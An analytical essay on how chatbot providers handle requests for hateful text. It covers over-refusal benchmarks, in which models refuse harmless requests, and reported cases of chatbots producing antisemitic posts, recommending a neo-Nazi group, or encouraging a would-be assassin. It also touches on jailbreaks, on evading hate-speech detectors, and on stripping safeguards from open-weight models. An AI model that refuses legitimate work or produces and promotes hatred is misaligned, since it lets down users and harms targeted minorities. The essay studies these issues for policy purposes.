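The leaflet can easily be separated from the lesson. If a pupil photographs the worksheet and posts the leaflet without the questions below it, the pupil has published it, and the teacher's purpose does not cover the post. The teacher is not responsible for the post unless they expected and accepted it. Jersild's introduction was part of the broadcast, so it reached everyone who watched from the start. A teacher can make the leaflet harder to separate from its context by printing comments beside each line.

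### Machine-written hate speech in research

Researchers have asked models to write hate speech for several years. In *ToxiGen* (2022), Hartvigsen and colleagues used GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, to generate roughly 274,000 statements about 13 minority groups, some hateful and some harmless. They wanted examples without slurs or swear words, because detectors tended to miss politely expressed hatred and to flag harmless posts that mentioned a minority. For part of the dataset, they used a detector to steer the model, as it wrote, towards sentences the detector would misjudge. Annotators who checked a difficult sample labelled 94.5% of the toxic examples as hate speech, and often could not tell generated sentences from human ones. Training existing detectors on the data made them considerably better at judging text written by people.

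*HateBench* (Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a newer collection of 7,838 texts from six language models about 34 identity groups, labelled by three people. Eight detectors generally recognised the hateful texts, but did worse on those from newer versions of the models. The paper also showed that an attacker could alter generated hate speech to evade a detector, with a success rate of up to 96.6%. This finding supports the case for such research, since a moderation team can hardly prepare for these texts without examples, but it also shows that defenders and attackers do similar work.

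Shen and colleagues collected their texts using both ordinary requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A scientist whose purpose German law expressly protects may therefore use the same methods as a propagandist, and a provider that looks only at the prompts will have difficulty telling the two apart.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

Developers call it over-refusal when a model declines a request that it could safely answer. Cui and colleagues tested for this in *OR-Bench* (2025). They had a model rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that still sounded suspicious, and had other models check the results. This produced 80,000 prompts in ten categories, including hate, along with about 1,000 especially difficult prompts and 600 harmful ones for comparison. Across 32 models, those that refused more of the harmful prompts also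 tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. The rank correlation was close to 0.9, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

In *FalseReject* (2025), Zhang and colleagues collected 16,000 requests of this kind in 44 categories and found that over-refusal persisted across 29 models. Extra training on their examples reduced it substantially without making the models less safe overall. The correlation in *OR-Bench* is therefore a tendency among the models tested, and developers can weaken it.

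Most of these prompts only sound harmful, unlike the three requests. The baker's speech, for example, really is a call to drive out a minority, and only its use makes it acceptable. *CASE-Bench* (2025), by Sun and colleagues, comes closer. It gives each of 450 questionable requests from an earlier test a safe and an unsafe context, making 900 pairs. People's judgments of whether a chatbot should answer changed significantly with the context. The models' answers often differed from those judgments, and commercial models in particular tended to refuse in contexts that people considered safe.

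The human judges in *CASE-Bench* could assume the described context was true, whereas a provider has only the user's word. The results therefore show that models respond too little to a user's purpose when it is known, but not how they should treat a purpose that might be invented. Developers have also replaced many of the models in all three tests, so the exact refusal rates are weak evidence of how chatbots behave at the end of 2026.

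The jugendschutz.net tests of Grok show how hard it is to score a single answer. Grok compiled a list of Holocaust-denying posts after refusing to do so months earlier, and the centre counted this as a failure. But the testers worked in youth protection and had a lawful use for the list, so an over-refusal test would count the earlier refusal as the mistake.

### Refusing what a provider cannot verify

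A cautious provider can argue that it should refuse all three requests. If the exemption depends on the user's purpose, the provider cannot tell whether the text is exempt. It cannot check whether the novel exists or whether the user is a teacher, and a propagandist will quickly learn what purpose to claim.

A chatbot's supplier arguably need not check why a user wants hateful text, since none of the exemptions requires a supplier to verify the purpose in advance. Nobody expects this of word processor makers, and printers and libraries don't demand proof from novelists. The law instead punishes the user if the text turns out to be propaganda rather than exempt work such as a novel.

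Unlike the maker of a word processor, a chatbot provider can build in a response to what a request contains, but that doesn't mean it must refuse whenever it is unsure. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a propaganda text for a lesson and 20 of them are lying. Refusing everyone turns away 49 honest users for each liar. If the chatbot instead asks which period and age group the lesson is for, half of the liars might give up, along with perhaps 5% of the honest users, or about five honest users for each liar. A practised liar would answer the question easily, and these figures are invented, but a provider could measure the real ones.

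What a user asks for is often better evidence of its intended use than the purpose they state. A novelist needs a speaker, a scene and listeners who react. Someone who says "for my novel" and then asks for a one-page text with a real town's name, a meeting place and a date is asking for a leaflet. A teacher rarely needs fifty versions of the same appeal, although a researcher may. A provider can look for such mismatches without having to guess the user's private intentions, and it can answer the part of the request that fits the stated purpose.

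A chatbot can also write the text so that the hateful passages are hard to separate from their context. In the novel, a neighbour could interrupt the baker after every few sentences, and every line of the training data could carry a label. But a novelist may have good artistic reasons for wanting the speech to be seductive and uninterrupted. The majority in *Jersild* was unwilling to let judges choose a journalist's methods, and a provider that insists on its own framing makes a similar choice for the novelist.

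Verified accounts would help researchers more than writers. A university can confirm that someone works on hate speech detection, and a provider could give that person access under conditions. An unpublished novelist has no institution that can confirm they are writing a novel. If providers answered only verified users, the exemption for art would in practice cover only people with a publisher, although none of the statutes requires one.

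## What harm hate speech law is meant to prevent, and whether a refusal prevents it

Refusing a novelist or a teacher is easier to justify if the refusal prevents a serious harm. Theorists disagree about what harm hate speech does, and most of them had posters, leaflets and shouted insults in mind, not text that someone requests from a chatbot and reads alone. A refusal also achieves less if the user can get the same text elsewhere.

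### Four accounts of the harm

On the most familiar account, hate speech does harm through what its audience does after hearing it. Listeners may attack members of the group, refuse them jobs or flats, or vote to take away their rights. In an extreme example, the Rwandan radio station RTLM incited its listeners to kill Tutsi during the genocide of 1994. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* distinguishes such propaganda, which members of one group often address to each other, from assaultive speech aimed directly at its targets. The leaflet in case B is mainly propaganda, because it asks the other residents to drive the minority out. On this account the leaflet does harm only if it influences somebody, and whether it does is a question of fact.

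The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron describes a harm that hate speech does even if nobody acts on it. In *Dignity and Defamation* (2010), he argues that members of a decent society can take it for granted, without needing a sign that says "Muslims Welcome", that others will treat them justly. Hateful posters undermine this assurance even if the police prevent every attack, because a member of the minority now has to think twice before taking a walk with the family. Other bigots also learn from the posters that they are not alone. Critics object that bans merely drive hatred underground, but Waldron answers that this "is the whole point", since isolated bigots find it harder to coordinate. He is concerned with published, lasting and visible text, not with private thoughts, and he expressly does not try to show that bans reduce violence or discrimination.

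The American legal scholars Mari Matsuda, Richard Delgado and Charles Lawrence start with the harm to the person attacked. In *Words That Wound* (1993), Lawrence writes of a "direct, immediate, and substantial injury", and Delgado describes mental and emotional distress. Matsuda adds that victims change how they behave to avoid further abuse, and so take less part in society. Katharine Gelber and Luke McNamara interviewed targets of racist speech and found that the harms often lasted, and that people did not always experience propaganda differently from personal abuse. A resident who finds the leaflet in the letterbox may well feel personally attacked, although its author wrote it for the neighbours.

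Rae Langton, Ishani Maitra and other philosophers of language argue that some speech subordinates people in itself, apart from any later effects. A hotel owner who puts up a "Whites Only" sign has made a rule that excludes people, even if none of them ever tries to book a room. Mary Kate McGowan thinks that hate speech can create discriminatory rules in much the same way. Hate speech may also rank a group as inferior or make discrimination against that group seem legitimate.

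The hotel owner can do this because the owner has authority over the hotel. A stranger who holds up the same sign on the pavement changes no rule, and much hate speech comes from strangers. Maitra answers that people can acquire authority when others go along with them, as when a member of a hiking party starts handing out tasks and nobody objects. A man who abuses a woman on a train may similarly gain some authority from the other passengers' silence. Some philosophers doubt that this harm is separate from the effects of speech, since it also depends on how an audience takes the words.

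### Critics of the bans

The American legal scholar C. Edwin Baker objected that bans violate the speaker's autonomy. He argued that the state may stop people from acting on their values but must let them express those values in words. Waldron replies that this assumes words cannot do the kind of damage that actions do, which is the point in dispute.

Ronald Dworkin, another legal philosopher, thought a democratic majority could fairly impose laws against discrimination only if the people who opposed them, including racists, had been free to argue against them, however viciously. Waldron accepts that a ban on hate speech may make these laws somewhat less legitimate, but he considers the loss tiny where the underlying question, such as whether all races are equal, is settled.

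Nadine Strossen, a former president of the American Civil Liberties Union, argues in *Hate* (2018) that there is no good evidence that bans reduce hatred, and that authorities often turn them against minorities and dissidents. She favors answering hateful speech instead. The legal scholar Eric Heinze objects to bans only in long-standing, stable and prosperous democracies. In *Hate Speech and Democratic Citizenship* (2016), he argues that these states can protect minorities by other means, so they have no adequate reason to exclude a viewpoint from public debate. He accepts that weaker democracies may need bans. Even Bousquet, who defends Waldron's approach, acknowledges in *Words That Harm* (2022) that its supporters must show both that hate speech can erode people's dignity and that regulation can protect it.

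The objections from autonomy and democracy apply only weakly to a chatbot's refusal, because a user who is refused can still write the leaflet, sign it and hand it out. These objections would be stronger if the state required every service to refuse, especially once people write most of their texts with such programs. Strossen's doubts about effectiveness are harder to answer. If it is difficult to show that the threat of prison reduces hatred, we also need good evidence that a refusal does, since users may get around it in minutes.

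### Applying the accounts to a chatbot's reply

In case A, a user who wants the leaflet asks the chatbot for it and keeps it private. The table shows whether this causes harm under each account, and what changes if someone publishes the text, if the user belongs to the minority, or if readers regard the chatbot as an authority.

| Account | Willing user reads it alone | Someone publishes it | User belongs to the targeted group | Readers treat the chatbot as an authority |
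|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and discrimination | Possible, if it hardens the user's views | Yes, if readers act on it | Unlikely from that reader | More likely, because readers may believe its accusations |
| Lost public assurance (Waldron) | No | Yes | Little from one private reply | Greater if the reply is public |
| Injury to the person addressed (Matsuda, Delgado) | No | Yes, for members who come across it | Yes, if the user did not ask for it | Probably worse |
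| Subordination (Langton, Maitra) | Doubtful | Depends on who publishes it and who objects | Possible, if the user accepts the chatbot's authority | Yes, at least on some versions |

The willing user in the second column probably needs no persuading, but the chatbot can direct them to a group as well as supply a text. In *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*, Allen (2025) describes talking to a Character.ai persona modelled on the fascist philosopher Julius Evola. The persona recommended the Australian National Socialist Network as a place to begin. Even if nobody else reads it, a reply like this can bring isolated bigots together, which is one of the results Waldron wants to prevent.

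Suppose a Jewish pupil asks for help with her history homework and the chatbot answers with an antisemitic tirade. On Matsuda and Delgado's account, the tirade alone injures her, although most hate speech laws would require a wider audience. If she instead asks for a typical propaganda text so that she can refute it, reading it may upset her, but the chatbot has not attacked her.

A chatbot's authority matters mostly when people ask it questions. If a user asks whether a minority is dangerous and a chatbot that millions consult says yes, the user may give the answer some of the trust they would give a reference book. A leaflet written to a user's instructions has no such authority, either with that user or with neighbours who see no chatbot's name on it. A user can restore the authority by posting a screenshot of the text with the comment that even the chatbot admits it. If the screenshot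 leaves out the instructions, readers may mistake the text for the chatbot's own judgement.

### How well chatbots persuade

If hate speech law is meant to prevent violence and discrimination, the case for applying it to generated text depends on whether that text changes people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with plans registered in advance, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them. A control group chatted about something non-political. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the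 debaters did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. This is worrying because propaganda can use as many false accusations as its author likes.

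Among the participants Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, the AI raised donations to a children's charity by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

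These results apply more to a chatbot that argues with people than to one that writes leaflets. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes and the AI could respond to each objection, whereas a leaflet cannot respond and few people will spend 14 minutes reading one. The closest real-world comparison is a propagandist who sets up a bot to exchange private messages with thousands of voters. Even then, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people a campaign reaches may matter more than how persuasive each exchange is.

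The proposals in these experiments concerned policy rather than hatred of any group. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) comes somewhat closer to hate speech, because much antisemitic propaganda consists of conspiracy theories. The researchers told a model to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory. On average, arguing for the theory raised belief by about as much as arguing against it lowered belief. However, more participants moved 40 points or more away from a theory (16%) than towards one (7%). A corrective conversation afterwards could reverse the increase in belief. The standard version of GPT-4o, with its safeguards, could also persuade people of a conspiracy theory, so a provider that screens only for openly hateful wording might miss such conversations.

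Experiments on attitudes toward other groups have mostly tried to make people friendlier. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes a December 2024 study in which a chatbot argued in favor of immigrants to some participants, while others watched a three-minute video of a person doing the same. *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (2026) used five rounds of conversation to test whether a chatbot could increase support for Latin American immigrants in the United States. In the experiments in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats and Republicans talked for ten minutes to a chatbot representing the other side.

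None of these experiments measured whether a chatbot can make people hate a minority, or whether they would then treat its members worse. The results on reducing hostility don't show how well a chatbot could create it, which may be easier or harder. Researchers have good ethical reasons not to test this directly. They could correct participants' beliefs at the end, as in the conspiracy study, but anyone who left early would miss the correction, and their hatred would put members of the minority at risk, who never agreed to take part.

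### Hateful content in circulation

There is clear evidence that people publish hateful material made with AI. In July 2024 a teenager murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, in northern England, and false rumours spread that he was a Muslim migrant. *Technology Evolves the Tactics* (Stevenson, 2025) reports that an account on X posted an AI-generated image less than three hours after the attack. It showed men in Muslim dress holding knives outside Parliament next to a crying child, and had about 900,000 views. AI-generated protest posters from a new TikTok account reached 57,000 views, apparently with help from a bot network. Someone also used a music generator to make a song with the words "hunt them down somehow".

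Riots followed in several English towns, but the view counts do not show that generated material helped to cause them. Those counts include people who scrolled past or were appalled, and the rumours did not depend on AI. These examples are also mainly pictures and songs. Chatbot text is harder to count because readers often cannot distinguish it from human writing, as ToxiGen found. Nobody can therefore say confidently how much of the hateful text online came from chatbots, or whether it replaced text that people would otherwise have written.

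### Extremists and their chatbots

Allen knows of only one confirmed case in which a chatbot helped someone radicalise himself towards political violence. In 2021, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a crossbow after weeks of conversation with a companion chatbot he called Sarai. He described himself as an assassin from Star Wars and expected to be reunited with Sarai after death, a fantasy the chatbot allegedly played along with. A policy against hateful text would not obviously have stopped him, because Chail got approval from Sarai, not propaganda about a minority.

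Extremists have used AI more often to plan attacks. Allen lists five cases from 2025, including the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs and a stabbing at a Finnish school. Providers have strong reasons to refuse help with explosives, but doing so prevents a different harm from refusing to write a leaflet. Allen concludes that chatbots built to recruit terrorists are "more a spectre than a reality", though he expects them to become easier to make.

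When Hall, the British terrorism reviewer, reported in July 2025, he did not know of any chatbot designed to radicalise people. He was not convinced that better AI-generated propaganda justified wider terrorism offences, because extremely persuasive propaganda already exists, such as images presenting the perpetrators of far-right massacres as saints. But he thought generative AI might eventually have its greatest effect through material that promotes tension between religious or racial groups without calling for terrorism. If he is right, counting attacks will miss most of the damage, but he offers no measurements to support this forecast.

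### The same text from another source

A user who wants a hateful leaflet can write one themselves, copy an old one from the internet, or ask another chatbot. Far-right users on several platforms exchange advice on how to get such material. Some make their content on fringe services with few safeguards and then return to the large networks to spread it, according to research that Stevenson summarises. Others ask somebody else to make material that might get their own accounts banned.

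They can also download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers that make it work. Users can run it without filters, and further training can remove its tendency to refuse. In November 2025 the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put these models less than a year behind the best closed ones, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the gap at several months. The gap hardly matters for writing a leaflet, since even GPT-3 could write convincing hateful sentences.

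Many people share models with the safeguards already removed. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracks 3,471 original repositories of this kind and 8,164 redistributions, so deleting an original often leaves copies behind. It also cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj of 8,608 uncensored models, which complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. That figure covers dangerous requests in general, so the rate for hate speech may differ. In Sokhansanj's study, 5% of the producers accounted for 60% of the models, which suggests that hosting sites could reduce the supply by acting against a fairly small number of accounts, at least until others upload the files again.

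Using such a model still takes some effort. A committed activist will manage it, but a teenager who wants to shock his classmates may not bother to find and install one. A refusal also hinders users much more when they want a large quantity of text, unless they have an open model that will write it overnight. Writing one leaflet by hand might take an hour, but writing 5,000 different posts for a network of fake accounts, at ten minutes each, would take about 21 working weeks.

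### One refusal and refusal everywhere

For texts that users intend to publish, a simple calculation shows what a provider would need to know:

texts prevented = N × p × (1 − s)

The number of publications that refusals prevent depends on how many of the refused users would have published the text, and how many of those publish a similar text anyway. Suppose a provider refuses 1,000 requests and 10% of the users would have published the result. If 95 of those 100 find a substitute, the refusals prevent five publications. If all the major services refuse and only 60 find one, the refusals prevent 40. These figures are invented, and nobody appears to have measured what share of would-be publishers of hateful text find a substitute. A provider can see in its records whether a user rephrases a refused request, but not whether the user then opens another program.

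A single refusal probably prevents very little violence or discrimination, because the people most likely to act on their hatred are also most likely to look for another source. Refusal by all the major services might prevent a useful share of the casual cases and make large campaigns more expensive. It would also keep the most persuasive models from being used to spread hatred in private conversations with voters, but this benefit would last only while those models remain clearly better than open ones. It isn't possible to estimate from this how many attacks refusals would prevent.

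On Waldron's account, refusing the user in case A prevents no harm by itself, since a leaflet that stays on the screen does not damage anyone's assurance. Refusing the user in case B helps only if the leaflet then never appears. Waldron thinks a few isolated incidents can have a disproportionate effect, so preventing the only leaflet in a town would matter more than preventing one of fifty.

One can extend Waldron's argument to the services themselves. If everyone knew that all the major chatbots would write a call for a minority's expulsion as readily as any other text, members of that minority might reasonably conclude that the companies did not regard them as equals. A general, publicly known policy of refusal could avoid giving that impression, even though open models remain available. Waldron did not make this argument, and it is weaker than his own because a company's policy is much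 less visible than a poster in the street.

Substitutes are less of a problem on Langton and Maitra's account, because a text from elsewhere may lack the authority of the original. If a trusted chatbot refuses to write that a minority is inferior, a user can easily get the sentence from a model altered to write anything, but few readers will regard that model as an authority. A single service can therefore prevent some of this harm. If its competitors give the hateful answer, however, users can quote them instead, so widespread refusal would prevent considerably more. It would achieve little against the leaflet, because its readers never learn which program wrote it.

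Matsuda and Delgado's account gives the least reason to refuse a user who asks for hateful text and keeps it private, because nobody in that conversation is injured. It gives a strong reason to prevent hateful replies that nobody requested, like the tirade the Jewish pupil received. A provider that trains its model not to produce such replies prevents the whole injury, even if its competitors do not do the same, because a pupil who wanted help with her homework will not seek the insult from another chatbot.

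## What refusal policies protect against on each view

Who counts as the speaker changes the provider's reason for having its chatbot refuse to write the leaflet, and which other requests it has reason to refuse. The user sees the same short reply in each case.

If the provider is the speaker, it refuses because it does not want to express the leaflet's message. If the user is the author, the provider is declining to help, like a printer who turns away a job. If no one is the speaker, the provider is withholding a hazardous product. If the provider is a host, refusing is moderation under its house rules, for the sake of its other users. If the law binds the provider directly, refusing is compliance, whatever the company thinks of the leaflet.

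### Five test requests

Suppose five people write to a chatbot. The first asks what a slur means and why it offends people. The second asks for the leaflet from case B to hand out. The third wants a joke that degrades a minority and promises not to show it to anyone. The fourth pastes in a politician's hateful speech and asks for a translation. The fifth is a novelist who wants the baker's speech.

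| Request | Provider speaks | User speaks | No one speaks | Provider is a host | Law binds the provider | Do the views agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slur explained | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Yes |
| Hateful leaflet | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Allow, then remove shared copies after notice | Refuse | All except the host view |
| Hateful joke kept private | Refuse | Allow | Usually allow | Allow | Depends on the law | No |
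| Translation of hate speech | Allow if marked as a translation | Depends on the user's purpose | Usually allow | Allow | Depends on the law | Partly |
| Novel's villain | Allow | Allow unless the novel is a pretext | Allow without a real place and date | Allow | Depends on the law | Mostly |

No view gives a reason to refuse to explain a slur, because an explanation mentions the word without using it against anyone, as any good dictionary does.

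The leaflet case is nearly as clear, except on the host view, because nobody has notified the provider of the leaflet. The provider may still refuse under its own terms, but the reasons for protecting hosts do not require it to read private texts in advance. Anyone who thinks providers are hosts and should refuse the leaflet therefore needs another reason for refusal.

The views disagree most about a hateful joke that the user promises to keep private. If the provider refuses because a speaker should not degrade a minority, the promise makes no difference, since that reason applies even with one listener. The promise matters if the provider refuses to avoid assisting an offence or adding to the danger, because a user who keeps the joke private commits no offence in most countries and one more unpublished joke adds very little danger. However, the provider can't check the promise. Under a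 ban like China's, which applies whether or not anyone publishes the text, the provider has to refuse anyway.

People do not usually attribute a speech to its interpreter, so even a provider that regards every reply as its own statement can translate hate speech, provided the reader can see that it is a translation. A refugee trying to understand a leaflet left on the door needs an accurate translation, and so does a moderator. The same service would help a propagandist reach readers in another language, so the user's purpose matters if the provider sees itself as a helper. The translation adds little danger where ordinary translation software could produce it.

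When a user requests a hateful speech for a fictional villain, a provider worried about hazardous text has reason to leave out details that would let the speech be used as a real leaflet, such as an actual place and date. Only a law that ignores purpose would require the provider to refuse to write the speech at all.

The reason for refusing also determines whether a disclaimer helps. A note that the provider rejects the views in a text removes much of the problem if the objection is that the provider would be saying them, but it does almost nothing if the objection is that someone may use the text, because the user can delete the note.

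### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, forbids hateful content targeting protected groups, including slurs, insults and "any language that demeans or dehumanizes". The ban applies at "root" level, so neither users nor businesses that build products on the models can switch it off. The models may refer to or depict hateful content "from an objective point of view" in critical, analytical or educational contexts, as long as they do not endorse or legitimise it.

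The document's examples reflect several of the reasons above. In one, a user asks for propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites" and for an explanation of why it is harmful. An answer that labels the quotation as propaganda and criticises it is acceptable, but one that presents the same words as a common slogan of the 1930s breaks the rules. The difference lies in what the chatbot appears to say about the quotation, which is a concern about the chatbot as a speaker.

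In another example, a user asks for a pamphlet to persuade young people to join the Islamic State group. The unacceptable answer opens with a disclaimer that the chatbot does not endorse these views, then supplies the pamphlet. The disclaimer might be enough if OpenAI cared only about what its chatbot seems to believe. Rejecting the answer makes more sense if the company does not want to help recruiters or put a usable pamphlet into circulation. A third user wants new ways to taunt a gay schoolmate, and in that case the chatbot is plainly refusing to help.

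The document sometimes combines two reasons in one sentence. Under its separate rule on illegal conduct, the model must refuse people who reveal an illicit purpose because helping them "would be an implicit endorsement", which treats help as a kind of statement. Under the same rule, the model may not ask users about their intentions to decide whether to refuse. A chatbot could still ask a teacher which age group a worksheet is for so that it can write a better one, but not to find out whether the teacher is lying.

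OpenAI's exception for translation, by contrast, rests mainly on product safety. The models may translate, summarise or correct otherwise disallowed text that the user has supplied, provided they add nothing disallowed. OpenAI reasons that a new version adds little danger when the user already has the text, and that many other tools can produce one. It is not entirely clear whether the exception covers hate speech. It applies to "restricted or sensitive content", and the rule on hateful content comes under the heading on sensitive content. However, that section's introduction gives erotica and gore as examples, and the exception's two worked examples concern a question about cannabis and a list of alumni.

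The novelist's position is also uncertain. OpenAI names art among the contexts that can justify erotica and gore, but not among those that can justify hateful content. A baker who speaks seductively for a whole page hardly presents an objective point of view, though the novel as a whole arguably depicts hatred critically. The moderation team that wants thousands of invented hateful posts has an even weaker case. The document rules out a "good cause" exception for new disallowed material, even for research that seems legitimate, whereas German law expressly exempts research from parts of its hate speech offence.

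OpenAI's rule against hateful content applies even to a joke that only the user will read. Users cannot override this rule, though they can override the default rule against abuse. A short, balding professor can therefore have the chatbot "roast" him and mock his hairline, but not degrade his own religion.

This strictness is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which says the company restricts intellectual freedom only when it considers this necessary. It describes the rules that users cannot override as mostly guarding against catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, lawbreaking and attempts to subvert the order in which the model prioritizes instructions. A joke that only the user reads fits none of these categories in most countries. OpenAI's broader aims include preventing serious harm to users or others and keeping its "license to operate".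 The second aim could explain the rule if OpenAI fears for its reputation, but OpenAI may also simply dislike having its product say such things.

### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, addresses its published rules to users rather than to the model. The latest version of its *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents. The policy forbids people to use the company's products to "incite, facilitate, or promote violent extremism, terrorism, or hateful behavior". It also forbids them to engage in or promote discrimination on grounds such as race, religion, caste or disability.

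This wording fits the view that the user is the author, since it treats the user as the person who acts and the company's product as the means. Other passages fit other views. The requirement that users obey the laws of their own jurisdiction is a compliance rule. Anthropic may also warn users, limit their access or close their accounts, much like a social network moderating its users. Automatic safeguards may block a reply too, although under the policy a block does not in itself mean that the user broke a rule. Blocking replies on those terms is reasonable for a company withholding a risky product, but it would be an odd way to treat someone the company was accusing of misconduct.

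Anthropic's policy does not define hateful behaviour, and its rule against promoting it has no exceptions for teaching, art or research. It needs such exceptions less than OpenAI's policy does, because a novelist who invents a hateful villain is not promoting hatred, and a translator of hateful text isn't necessarily promoting it either. But a user can't tell from the policy whether Claude will write a hateful joke for private use. Anthropic's 2023 policy used the term "hate speech" and forbade users to encourage it, or to encourage discriminatory practices that could harm people because of their protected attributes. The current wording focuses on behaviour.

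Separate rules cover some propaganda that contains no insults. Anthropic forbids deceptive information about groups and events, as well as conspiracy stories meant to target a group. Trying to spread the politely worded claim that the gas chambers were used only for disinfection would break the first rule, and an invented accusation that a minority kidnaps children would probably break both.

OpenAI's document sets out how a model should answer, while Anthropic's covers what customers may do with the answers. OpenAI also has usage policies for its customers, and Anthropic trains its models on a "constitution" of principles, as *SpecEval* (2025) notes. Because the two documents have different purposes, a difference in wording doesn't prove that the chatbots behave differently. Companies also want different things from their models. xAI's instruction that Grok should not avoid "politically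 incorrect" claims was also an editorial choice, and it preceded Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025.

### Comparing what chatbots do

A company's written rules describe how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*, partly because training lags behind new versions of the text and can never cover every situation. In March 2026 it published test scenarios that cover as many of the document's statements as possible, with a few examples for each. It reports broad improvement over time, but says a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules. *SpecEval* also tests whether models follow their developers' rules, using other models as judges.

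Such tests measure how well a chatbot follows a given rule, so a chatbot that refuses to write any villain would score well if the rule forbade villains. To compare companies, a tester needs a single standard, and different views of who the speaker is lead to different standards. In the following example, which uses invented figures, a tester has sent each request 100 times to two chatbots and counted the refusals.

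| Request | Refusals by chatbot X | Refusals by chatbot Y |
|---|---|---|
| Slur explained | 10 | 1 |
| Hateful leaflet | 98 | 90 |
| Hateful joke kept private | 95 | 20 |
| Translation of hate speech | 80 | 5 |
| Novel's villain | 60 | 5 |

A tester who thinks that a chatbot should never produce hateful text, whatever the purpose, counts every refusal as correct except refusals to explain the slur. By that standard, chatbot X gets 423 of 500 replies right and Y gets 219. Another tester thinks that a provider should refuse only to help people spread hatred, and assumes that the translator and the novelist are honest. By that standard, Y scores 459 and X scores 253. Both testers have counted correctly, so readers learn little about which chatbot is better from a ranking that gives each one a single figure for hate speech, unless the tester also publishes the results for each kind of request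 and explains which refusals count as successes.

### Rules that go further than the law

*Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the debate by the philosopher Brown (2026), summarises Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama's 2024 study of companies' content policies for generative AI. They concluded that these policies do not match international human rights standards and go well beyond the interests that justify restricting speech. They also thought the policies might be biased on particular topics, such as transgender athletes, but did not recommend that governments intervene.

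OpenAI's rule illustrates the first complaint because it forbids insults that merely offend, which Canada's offence leaves out. The rule also doesn't require the speech to be public or made with a particular state of mind, so it covers much speech that is lawful in every country with a narrow hate speech offence. Nearly everything it covers is lawful in the United States.

Lawmakers designed human rights standards mainly to restrain states, which can fine or imprison people. Brown describes an argument for extending these standards to social networks, because companies that control a public forum must respect freedom of expression there. A private chat window is a poor example of a public forum because the user is the only person in it.

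The usual reply to the complaint is that a company may choose what it will write. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, compares AI companies to publishers who set a newspaper's editorial line. In his view, companies have a claim to protection from the state whether they try to avoid what he calls "supposed hate speech" or advertise "uncensored" models. Brown points to *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court treated social networks' moderation choices as expressive. By the same reasoning, a provider arguably expresses something when it doesn't let its chatbot write the kinds of posts a network would exclude.

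The comparison can be challenged even in the United States. Volokh quotes Justice Barrett, who asked in the same case whether a human has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners merely tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content. A provider with detailed written rules has a stronger claim to have made such a choice, because its staff decided which cases should count, though a model still applies the rules. Brown adds that conduct is expressive under American law only if an audience would recognise a message in it. A user who gets a refusal may think a filter blocked the request and not recognise any message.

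A company that defends its refusals as editorial choices also makes it easier to argue that the texts its chatbot writes are the company's own. Volokh accepts this. He claims a publisher's rights for AI companies, but he also thinks that they can be liable for libel and that Section 230 does not protect them. A provider that calls its chatbot a neutral tool when someone sues over an output will find it awkward to claim editorial freedom when a state tries to regulate its refusals.

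A provider could defend its refusals without claiming to be a speaker. A printer may turn away a leaflet without becoming the author of everything else it prints, and the same is true of a provider that declines a request. This defence fits the view that the user is the author. It gives the company no constitutional right as a speaker, but for most refusals the provider needs only the ordinary freedom to decline business.

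European law limits that freedom somewhat. Bassini points out that Article 14(4) of the Digital Services Act requires services to consider the rights "of all parties involved", including freedom of expression, when they restrict users under their terms. The duty applies to intermediaries, so a provider that claims a host's protection from liability would find it hard to also claim a newspaper's freedom to reject whatever it dislikes.

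Users may have a stronger objection to some refusals than to others. Brown discusses a proposed right of citizens to information, which could mean either that governments must leave the providers of information alone or that governments may insist on fair answers to disputed questions. Neither reading helps the user who orders the leaflet much, because that user already knows what it is supposed to say. A user who is refused an explanation of what a slur means, or of what Holocaust deniers claim and why they are wrong, does lose information. On the second reading, a government could try to require answers to such questions, although a company that regards the answers as its own speech would object.

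### One standard for every country

A provider with users in a hundred countries also has to decide whether its chatbot should refuse in one country what it writes in another. A speaker with convictions would say much the same everywhere and stay silent only where the law required it. A provider that declines to help with wrongdoing would look at where the user means to publish the text, which is not always where the user lives, since someone in Texas can order a leaflet for a town in Bavaria. A maker of hazardous products would consider local conditions, because the same accusation may be far more dangerous in a town where a murder has just set off rumours. A host can limit a block on a shared text to the countries where the text is illegal, and a provider that aims only to comply with the law has to follow each country's law as it is.

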